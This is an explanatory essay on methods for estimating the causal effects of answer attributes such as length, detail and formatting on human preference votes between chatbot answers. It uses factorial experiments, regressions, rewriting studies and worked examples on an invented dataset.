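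To separate the effects of different attributes, researchers could use a factorial design, tossing a coin to set each attribute of each answer. With five attributes, each answer would have 32 possible versions. Overlap would hold because every combination of attributes could occur. Long answers would be no more likely than short ones to contain jargon or lists, so no attribute could confound another.

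The usual quantity to estimate is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Let $Y$ be 1 if answer A wins, $T_{\text{other}}$ be A's other attributes and $T_B$ be all the attributes of answer B. Then

$$\text{AMCE}=\mathbb{E}\,[Y(1,T_{\text{other}},T_B)-Y(0,T_{\text{other}},T_B)].$$

An attribute's effect is how much adding it to an answer changes that answer's chance of winning, averaged over everything else about the two answers. When researchers randomise each attribute independently, they can estimate this effect by subtracting the win rate of answers without the attribute from the win rate of answers with it. This requires no regression and works however people weigh the attributes.

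An AMCE looks smaller than a skew because in half the pairs both answers have the attribute or neither does, so the attribute can't affect the choice. If people choose the longer answer in 33.7% of the pairs that differ in length, long answers win $0.5\times33.7\%+0.5\times50\%=41.9\%$ overall and short ones win 58.1%. The AMCE is the difference, −16.3 points, which equals the skew (33.7%) minus 50.

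The average also depends on how often each combination of features appears. Suppose that making an answer longer raises its chance of winning by 10 points if it uses lists, because readers can skim it, and lowers it by 20 points if it is solid prose. With lists in half the answers, the AMCE of length is $0.5\times10-0.5\times20=-5$ points. With lists in 90% of them, it is +7. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving every combination equal weight unless there is a good reason not to, but note that researchers can also match the weights to the real world. For a chatbot developer, the mix of answers the chatbot actually writes would usually be more relevant.

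The design also makes better use of each judgement, because one choice provides information about every attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 1,500 judgements, 300 for each of five attributes, and got intervals of up to about ±10 points. A factorial design with 1,500 judgements of different pairs would give an interval of about ±3.6 points for every attribute. Testing whether one attribute changes the effect of another takes more data, since the interval for the difference is twice as wide.

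In Hainmueller and colleagues' experiment on presidential candidates, 311 people each saw up to six pairs. The candidates had eight attributes, with 186,624 possible combinations, and the 1,733 completed comparisons covered only a tiny fraction of them. Those comparisons are enough to estimate the average effect of each attribute, but far too few to compare particular combinations. The confidence intervals have to allow for repeated judgements by the same person. The method also assumes that earlier pairs don't affect later choices and that it doesn't matter which answer comes first. Arena's votes favour the answer on the left, so researchers should randomise the positions too. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) addresses how to check results while the data are still coming in.

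### Why chatbot answers are harder to randomise

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomises several attributes of chatbot answers in this way and has people choose between them. In one of the nearest studies, *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), people got film recommendations from chatbots that were varied only in humour. In another, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India chose between two medical chatbots for each of three diseases. Their choices show which chatbot they preferred, but not the separate effects of its attributes.

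The survey itself would be feasible to run. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study, 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) introduces free software for conjoint studies with AI-generated material and demonstrates it with pictures of care robots that vary in size, style, location and means of moving.

Written answers are harder to vary one feature at a time than a table of candidate attributes, where changing a candidate's age from 45 to 60 leaves the other entries unchanged. Researchers can randomise instructions such as "write a short, detailed answer without jargon", but the text still depends on how the language model carries them out. If the model adds 50 words whenever it adds detail, length and detail are aliased again despite the randomisation. Researchers would therefore need to measure length,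 detail and jargon in the finished texts before showing them to anyone, and rewrite those that miss their targets.

Some combinations of features may be impossible, such as a 30-word answer with ten examples. Hainmueller and colleagues faced the same problem in an experiment on immigration, so they required profiles of immigrants in highly skilled jobs, such as doctors, to include at least two years of college. Researchers can rule out impossible answers in the same way, but they must then compare long and short answers only at levels of detail possible for both.

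## What each method can establish about cause

Nobody knows the true effect of length on real votes, so researchers can't test a method by comparing its estimate with it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that, because true effects are unknown, research on text has no real-world benchmarks for causal estimates. In the invented dataset of length and detail, the true effect of length is known to be zero. The more detailed answer wins 73.1% of the time and is also the longer one in 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs. Any effect of length that a method finds there is an error.

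A regression gives length the correct coefficient of 0 if the dataset records detail perfectly, but 0.78 if it doesn't record detail at all.

### A detail label that is right 80% of the time

Suppose that a language model labels the more detailed answer in each pair and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is longer. The shorter answer really is more detailed in 1,000 pairs, and the model picks it in 800 of them. In the other 9,000 pairs the shorter answer is less detailed, but the model wrongly picks it in 1,800. So only 800 of the 2,600 shorter answers labelled "more detailed" deserve the label, and as a group they win

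$$0.308\times 73.1\%+0.692\times 26.9\%=41.1\%.$$

Among longer answers with the same label, the label is correct for 7,200 of 7,400, and the group wins 71.9% of the time. Length therefore seems to raise the win rate by 31 percentage points. Without the label, the apparent effect was 37 points, so adding the label removes only about a sixth of the false effect.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy. The win rates are for answers labelled more detailed.

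| Label accuracy | Wins when longer | Wins when shorter | Detail coefficient | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 73.1% | 69.3% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 72.8% | 58.3% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 71.9% | 41.1% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 50% (guessing) | 68.5% | 31.5% | 0.00 | 0.78 |

At 80% label accuracy, length looks more than twice as important as detail. Even at 95%, which most researchers would accept, length still gets half the weight of detail. The error is this large because overlap is weak. Only 1,000 pairs can separate the two features, and the mislabelled pairs from the other 9,000 swamp them. If length and detail were unrelated, the same label errors would shrink the coefficient for detail but leave length at zero. Correcting the weights with a human-labelled sample helps, but collecting more votes doesn't.

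### A discovered feature that blends the two

A method that discovers features may find one that a language model describes as "thorough answers". Suppose this feature marks the more detailed answer in the 9,000 pairs where that answer is also longer. In the other 1,000 pairs, it marks the more detailed answer in half and the longer answer in the rest. A regression with this feature and length gives the feature a coefficient of 0.94 and length −0.06, so voters seem to dislike length slightly. If the feature marked the longer answer in all 1,000 pairs, it would be identical to length, and no regression could separate them. A regression on the feature alone would then give it 0.78, and readers would interpret this as a preference for detail or for length depending on the feature's description.

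Egami and colleagues point out that if researchers discover features and estimate their effects on the same texts, the features depend on which texts and responses happened to be in the sample. A different sample would have produced different features, so it isn't clear which effect they are estimating. Discovering features on one part of the data and estimating effects on the other fixes the definition of the features before estimation starts.

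Discovering features in one part of the data and estimating their effects in another doesn't deal with confounders. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer discovered features in two thirds of a set of Donald Trump's tweets and estimated their effects on the remaining third. They estimated that tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton lowered Democrats' ratings by 45 points on a scale from −200 to 200. Those tweets also tended to be less positive in tone, and adding tone to the regression reduced the estimate to 34 points. The conclusion still held, but one extra control had removed about a quarter of the estimated effect, and others may be needed.

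### A rewriter that adds detail

Now suppose that researchers ask a language model to make an answer longer and change nothing else, then have people choose between the two versions. If the model only pads the answer, each version wins half the votes, which is correct. But if it also adds detail in 30% of cases, the longer version wins

$$0.7\times 50\%+0.3\times 73.1\%=56.9\%.$$

In an experiment with 100 pairs, this result could easily be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval would run from 53.8% to 60.0%, and the researchers would report a clear preference for length that doesn't exist.

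RATE's second rewrite cancels changes that the model makes both when lengthening and when shortening, such as correcting typos. Here, lengthening adds detail and shortening removes it, so the longer version still has extra detail in 30% of cases and still wins 56.9% of the time. The second rewrite would help if the model kept the added detail when shortening the answer, because both versions would then have it.

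Two of the checks that Reber and colleagues describe would miss this error. The first compares the scores of the original answers with their scores after two rewrites, where a difference reveals off-target changes. A model that adds detail and then removes it returns the answer to its original level of detail, so the scores match. The second check increases the correlation between attributes in the original answers and tests whether the estimate changes. The estimate would stay at 56.9% because the error comes from the rewriting model, not from the mix of original answers.

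A better check is to measure detail in the finished pairs and discard those that differ in it. Suppose a mediocre checker catches 80% of the pairs with added detail and wrongly rejects 20% of those without it. Out of every 100 pairs, 6 with added detail and 56 without it remain, and the longer version wins 52.2% of them. The checker removes about two thirds of the error, whereas an equally accurate label removed only a sixth in the regression. The checker does better because most of the rewritten pairs were already alike in detail.

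Scoring the pairs with a reward model adds a different risk. Suppose the reward model was trained on the 10,000 votes but detects detail no better than the 80% label does, so it gives detail a weight of 0.29 and length a weight of 0.65. Even with a perfect rewriter, padding would raise the score by 0.65, equivalent to a 65.7% win rate. This is a correct causal estimate for the reward model, but people shown the same two versions would choose each equally often.

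### Randomising length and detail separately

If researchers randomise length and detail in a factorial experiment and the finished texts match the assignments, the average effect is 23.1 points for detail and zero for length.

If the model adds detail to 30% of the answers that should be long and plain, 65% of the long answers are detailed, compared with 50% of the short ones. The estimate for length rises to 3.5 points and that for detail falls to 19.6. These errors are smaller than the 6.9 points in the rewriting experiment, partly because half of the long answers were already meant to be detailed. They are also easier to correct. Long plain answers and short detailed ones are both common in this experiment, so researchers can measure detail in the finished texts and add it to a regression without the overlap problem.

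### The methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | What a causal reading assumes | Typical failure | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on measured features | Which counts predict votes when the other counts are equal? | The regression includes every confounder, and there is overlap | Length gets credit for unmeasured detail | Have people rate detail in a sample of pairs, add the ratings and see whether the length coefficient moves |
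| Regression on labelled properties | Which judged qualities predict votes when the others are equal? | The same, plus accurate labels | Label errors move credit to features that a program counts exactly | Compare the weights under machine and human labels on a random sample |
| Regression on discovered features | Which recurring differences predict votes? | The same, plus descriptions that fit the features | One feature blends two properties | Read pairs in which the two properties point in opposite directions, then re-estimate on fresh votes |
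| Rewriting scored by a reward model | How does an edit change the model's score? | Side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite or interact with the attribute | The rewriter changes something else, or readers take the result as a fact about people | Measure other properties in the finished pairs, and show some pairs to people |
| Rewriting judged by people | How does an edit change votes on these answers? | The edit changes only the attribute | People react to awkward wording or altered content | Include pairs rewritten without changing the attribute, which should split evenly |
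| Factorial experiment | How does each attribute change votes, averaged over the others? | The finished texts match their assignments, and every combination is possible | Two attributes still change together | Compare the other attributes between texts with and without each assigned one |

The experiments need fewer assumptions about where the answers came from, but each covers only the edits that one language model made to one set of answers. A regression on natural votes applies more broadly, to whatever chatbots wrote.

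### When an attribute can't change alone

These calculations assumed that an answer can become longer without becoming more detailed. That is reasonable, since a writer can add padding. It is harder to change only the level of detail. Adding an example also adds words and a claim that may be wrong, and if the word count is fixed, the writer must remove something else. There may be no text that is "more detailed but otherwise identical", in which case there is no pair of answers to compare.

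Feder and colleagues give the more extreme example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant. They also describe a case where the edit is possible but its limits are unclear. Changing a text from American to British English means changing "colors" to "colours", but it means changing "congress" to "parliament" only if institutions count as part of the attribute. Some combinations are possible but rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that work-related questions tend to get formal answers, so a dataset may contain almost no informal answers to them.

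Fong and Grimmer call such attributes latent treatments, because a researcher can change them only by changing the text. Assigning texts to readers at random therefore isn't enough to isolate an attribute's effect. They illustrate this with a hypothetical study of campaign advertisements, half of which have a second property that the researcher hasn't measured. Negative advertisements lower turnout by 11 points if they have this property and by 5 if they don't, for an average of 8. Suppose every reader gets an advertisement at random, but most of the negative ones come from the group where turnout is lower to begin with. A simple comparison then gives 10.7 points instead of 8, because the negative advertisements still differ from the others in the unmeasured property.

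Researchers also cannot require that nothing else in the text be correlated with the attribute. Fong and Grimmer show this by copying the attribute and moving 20% of the texts in each group to the other. The copy is still correlated with the original and still seems to affect the outcome, so it looks like a confounder. The 80% label for detail was such a copy. Researchers therefore have to decide which properties are different enough from detail to count as rival explanations, and they cannot settle this with a statistical test.

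### Making the question answerable

When features can't be separated, researchers usually estimate a different effect. The simplest choice is the combined effect of those features. If detail always takes extra words, researchers can estimate the effect of detail together with the words it needs, which is the combined effect of 0.6 in the earlier example of voters who disliked length. Fong and Grimmer allow this but warn that it can make results hard to connect to a theory about one attribute.

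Fong and Grimmer prefer to write many versions of each attribute and average over them. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used 100 wordings of a statement about an existing US commitment and mixed them with other arguments, for a total of 555,660 possible texts. The commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in the first run and 2.7 in the second. The statements often mentioned dates, which could have made the commitment seem long-standing. Because some versions had dates and others didn't, they could add dates to the regression without running a new experiment, which would not have been possible with one text per condition. The estimates became 4.7 and 2.5.

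For observational data, Gui and Veitch redefine the effect so that overlap can hold. They divide a text into parts that reflect only the attribute, parts that reflect only other properties, and parts that reflect both. They then adjust for everything except the first kind. Since nobody can make this division by hand, they train a language model to predict each text's outcome $Y$ twice, once as if the text had attribute $A$ and once as if it didn't:

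$$\eta(X)=\big(Q(0,X),\,Q(1,X)\big).$$

These two numbers replace the full text $X$ as the control, and the effect for texts with the attribute is

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}_{X\mid A=1}\Big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \eta(X),A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \eta(X),A=0]\Big].$$

In the invented dataset, a model that recognised detail would predict 73.1% for a detailed answer and 26.9% for a plain one, whether it treated the answer as long or short. Controlling for these predictions would therefore amount to controlling for detail, and the estimated effect of length would be zero.

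Gui and Veitch used the method to study how politeness affected whether complaints to a US financial regulator got a response within 15 days. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get one before adjustment and 20.0 points more likely after it (interval 17.1 to 22.9). The result depends heavily on the adjustment, and the change of sign doesn't show that the adjusted figure is right. The interval is probably too narrow, because in simulations with known effects the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% to 87% of the time. The method also assumes that the text contains every common cause of the attribute and the outcome. For chatbot votes, a voter's background may be a common cause that neither answer fully reveals.

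In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) create versions of a text by adjusting a language model's internal features, and acknowledge that such changes are rarely "surgical". To correct for side effects, they control for an embedding of the finished text, after removing information about the attribute from it. A detailed embedding would otherwise reveal which version each text was, and a crude one would miss some of the side effects. In partly simulated data, this method estimated the effects more accurately than controlling for the full embedding.

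The same step could fail on ordinary votes. If we removed from the measure of detail everything that length predicts, the remainder would be uncorrelated with length, so controlling for it in a linear regression would leave the false 37-point effect of length unchanged.

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) compares two mixes of texts rather than two versions of one text. It scores every text for how strongly it shows a feature, then compares the average outcome when high-scoring texts become more common with the average when low-scoring texts do. The scores must stay between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, so every text has some chance of appearing on either side of the comparison and overlap holds by construction.

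We can apply this definition to length by scoring every longer answer 0.8 and every shorter one 0.2. Shifting towards length gives a win rate of 0.8 × 68.5% + 0.2 × 31.5% = 61.1%, and shifting away from it gives 38.9%. Under this definition, the effect of length is 22 points, even though voters in this dataset ignore length. That figure correctly describes what would happen if a site showed more of the longer answers that chatbots already write, since those answers are usually more detailed, but it would badly mislead a developer considering padding, which adds length without detail.

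Wibisono and Wang partly address this by letting the user declare some of the text unmodifiable, such as the subject of a course in a university catalogue, and searching only the rest. But the user has to decide which parts those are. Wibisono and Wang count "terse or detailed" as a matter of style, which makes sense for a course description, but in an answer about medicines, changing the level of detail changes the content.

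Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, have a language model generate or reproduce each text. They then use the model's internal representation of the text as a source of controls when estimating the effect of a feature chosen in advance. This avoids guessing the representation from the finished text, but the features still have to occur in enough different combinations.

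### From edited pairs to natural votes

An effect can be real in edited pairs and still fail to predict ordinary votes. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version of an answer only 33.7% of the time, though longer answers tend to win on Arena. Both results can be true of the same voters. A win rate of 33.7% corresponds to log-odds of −0.68. Suppose we give the voters in the invented dataset that much dislike of length, and keep their liking for detail at 1. When the longer answer is also the more detailed one, its log-odds are 0.32 and it wins 58.0% of the time. When it is the less detailed one, it wins 15.7%. Altogether the longer answer wins

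$$0.9\times 58.0\%+0.1\times 15.7\%=53.8\%.$$

Longer answers win most of the votes even though every voter dislikes length. The experiment correctly showed that people prefer shorter versions, but a developer who shortened answers by cutting details would still lose votes.

People may also notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the preference for structure was stronger among people judging edited pairs than in the training data. This is plausible, but their data can't test it because a reward model made most of the choices in the training data. A fair test would have the same people judge both edited and natural pairs.

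*Mind the Style* (2026) had some people use a friendly chatbot and others a direct one, so each person saw only one style. The friendly chatbot's average ratings were slightly higher for helpfulness (6.16 vs. 5.98) and naturalness (5.12 vs. 4.92), but neither difference was significant. On Arena, where voters see both answers, very positive answers usually beat neutral ones. Together, these results suggest that a preference between two answers on one screen may be a poor guide to how satisfied someone will be with a single answer. They don't establish that seeing both answers matters, because the tasks, chatbots and measures also differed.

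An effect estimated from one text per condition may also depend on everything else in that text, so Fong and Grimmer describe it as local. For example, an extra 50 words may help a ten-word answer and hurt a 600-word one. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not cover the ways attributes vary in natural writing.

A voting site could avoid most of these problems by editing a random share of answers just before showing them to visitors. The experiment would then include the prompts, voters and competing answers that researchers want to study. Researchers would still have to check what the edits changed, and the result would hold only for the chatbots and visitors from that period.

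### Cause and bias

Suppose a flawless experiment shows that adding detail raises an answer's win rate from 50% to 73.1%. The causal effect is 23.1 points whether the voters' preference is sensible or a bias. The preference is sensible if the details are true and the voters wanted them. Most people would call it a bias if the chatbot invented the details and the voters were impressed because they didn't check.

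To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence about why the attribute attracts votes. They could repeat the experiment with a fact-check beside each answer. If the effect fell from 23 points to 5, most of it would have depended on false beliefs, which the voters would presumably want to correct. If it stayed at 23, voters would be choosing detail knowing how accurate each answer was. For formatting, researchers could test how well people understood the answers afterwards. If people understood the formatted version better, choosing it would be reasonable even if they had never thought about the formatting.

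In PRISM, people who asked for longer answers also tended to give length more weight. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* estimates this link at 0.78 rating points per standard deviation of requests, compared with an average weight of 5.56. The participants' comments also praised detail more often than brevity (32% against 12%). Some of the preference for length therefore looks like a conscious taste. But the requests account for only a small part of the weight, and we can't call the rest a bias just because nobody asked for it, since people also value things they seldom ask for, such as correct spelling.

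A developer shouldn't always follow voters' preferences, even informed ones. When Arena's voters rewarded chatbots for complying with toxic requests, they could see what they were getting, so they probably weren't making a mistake. A developer may still decline to train a chatbot on those votes, because the harm would fall on other people.
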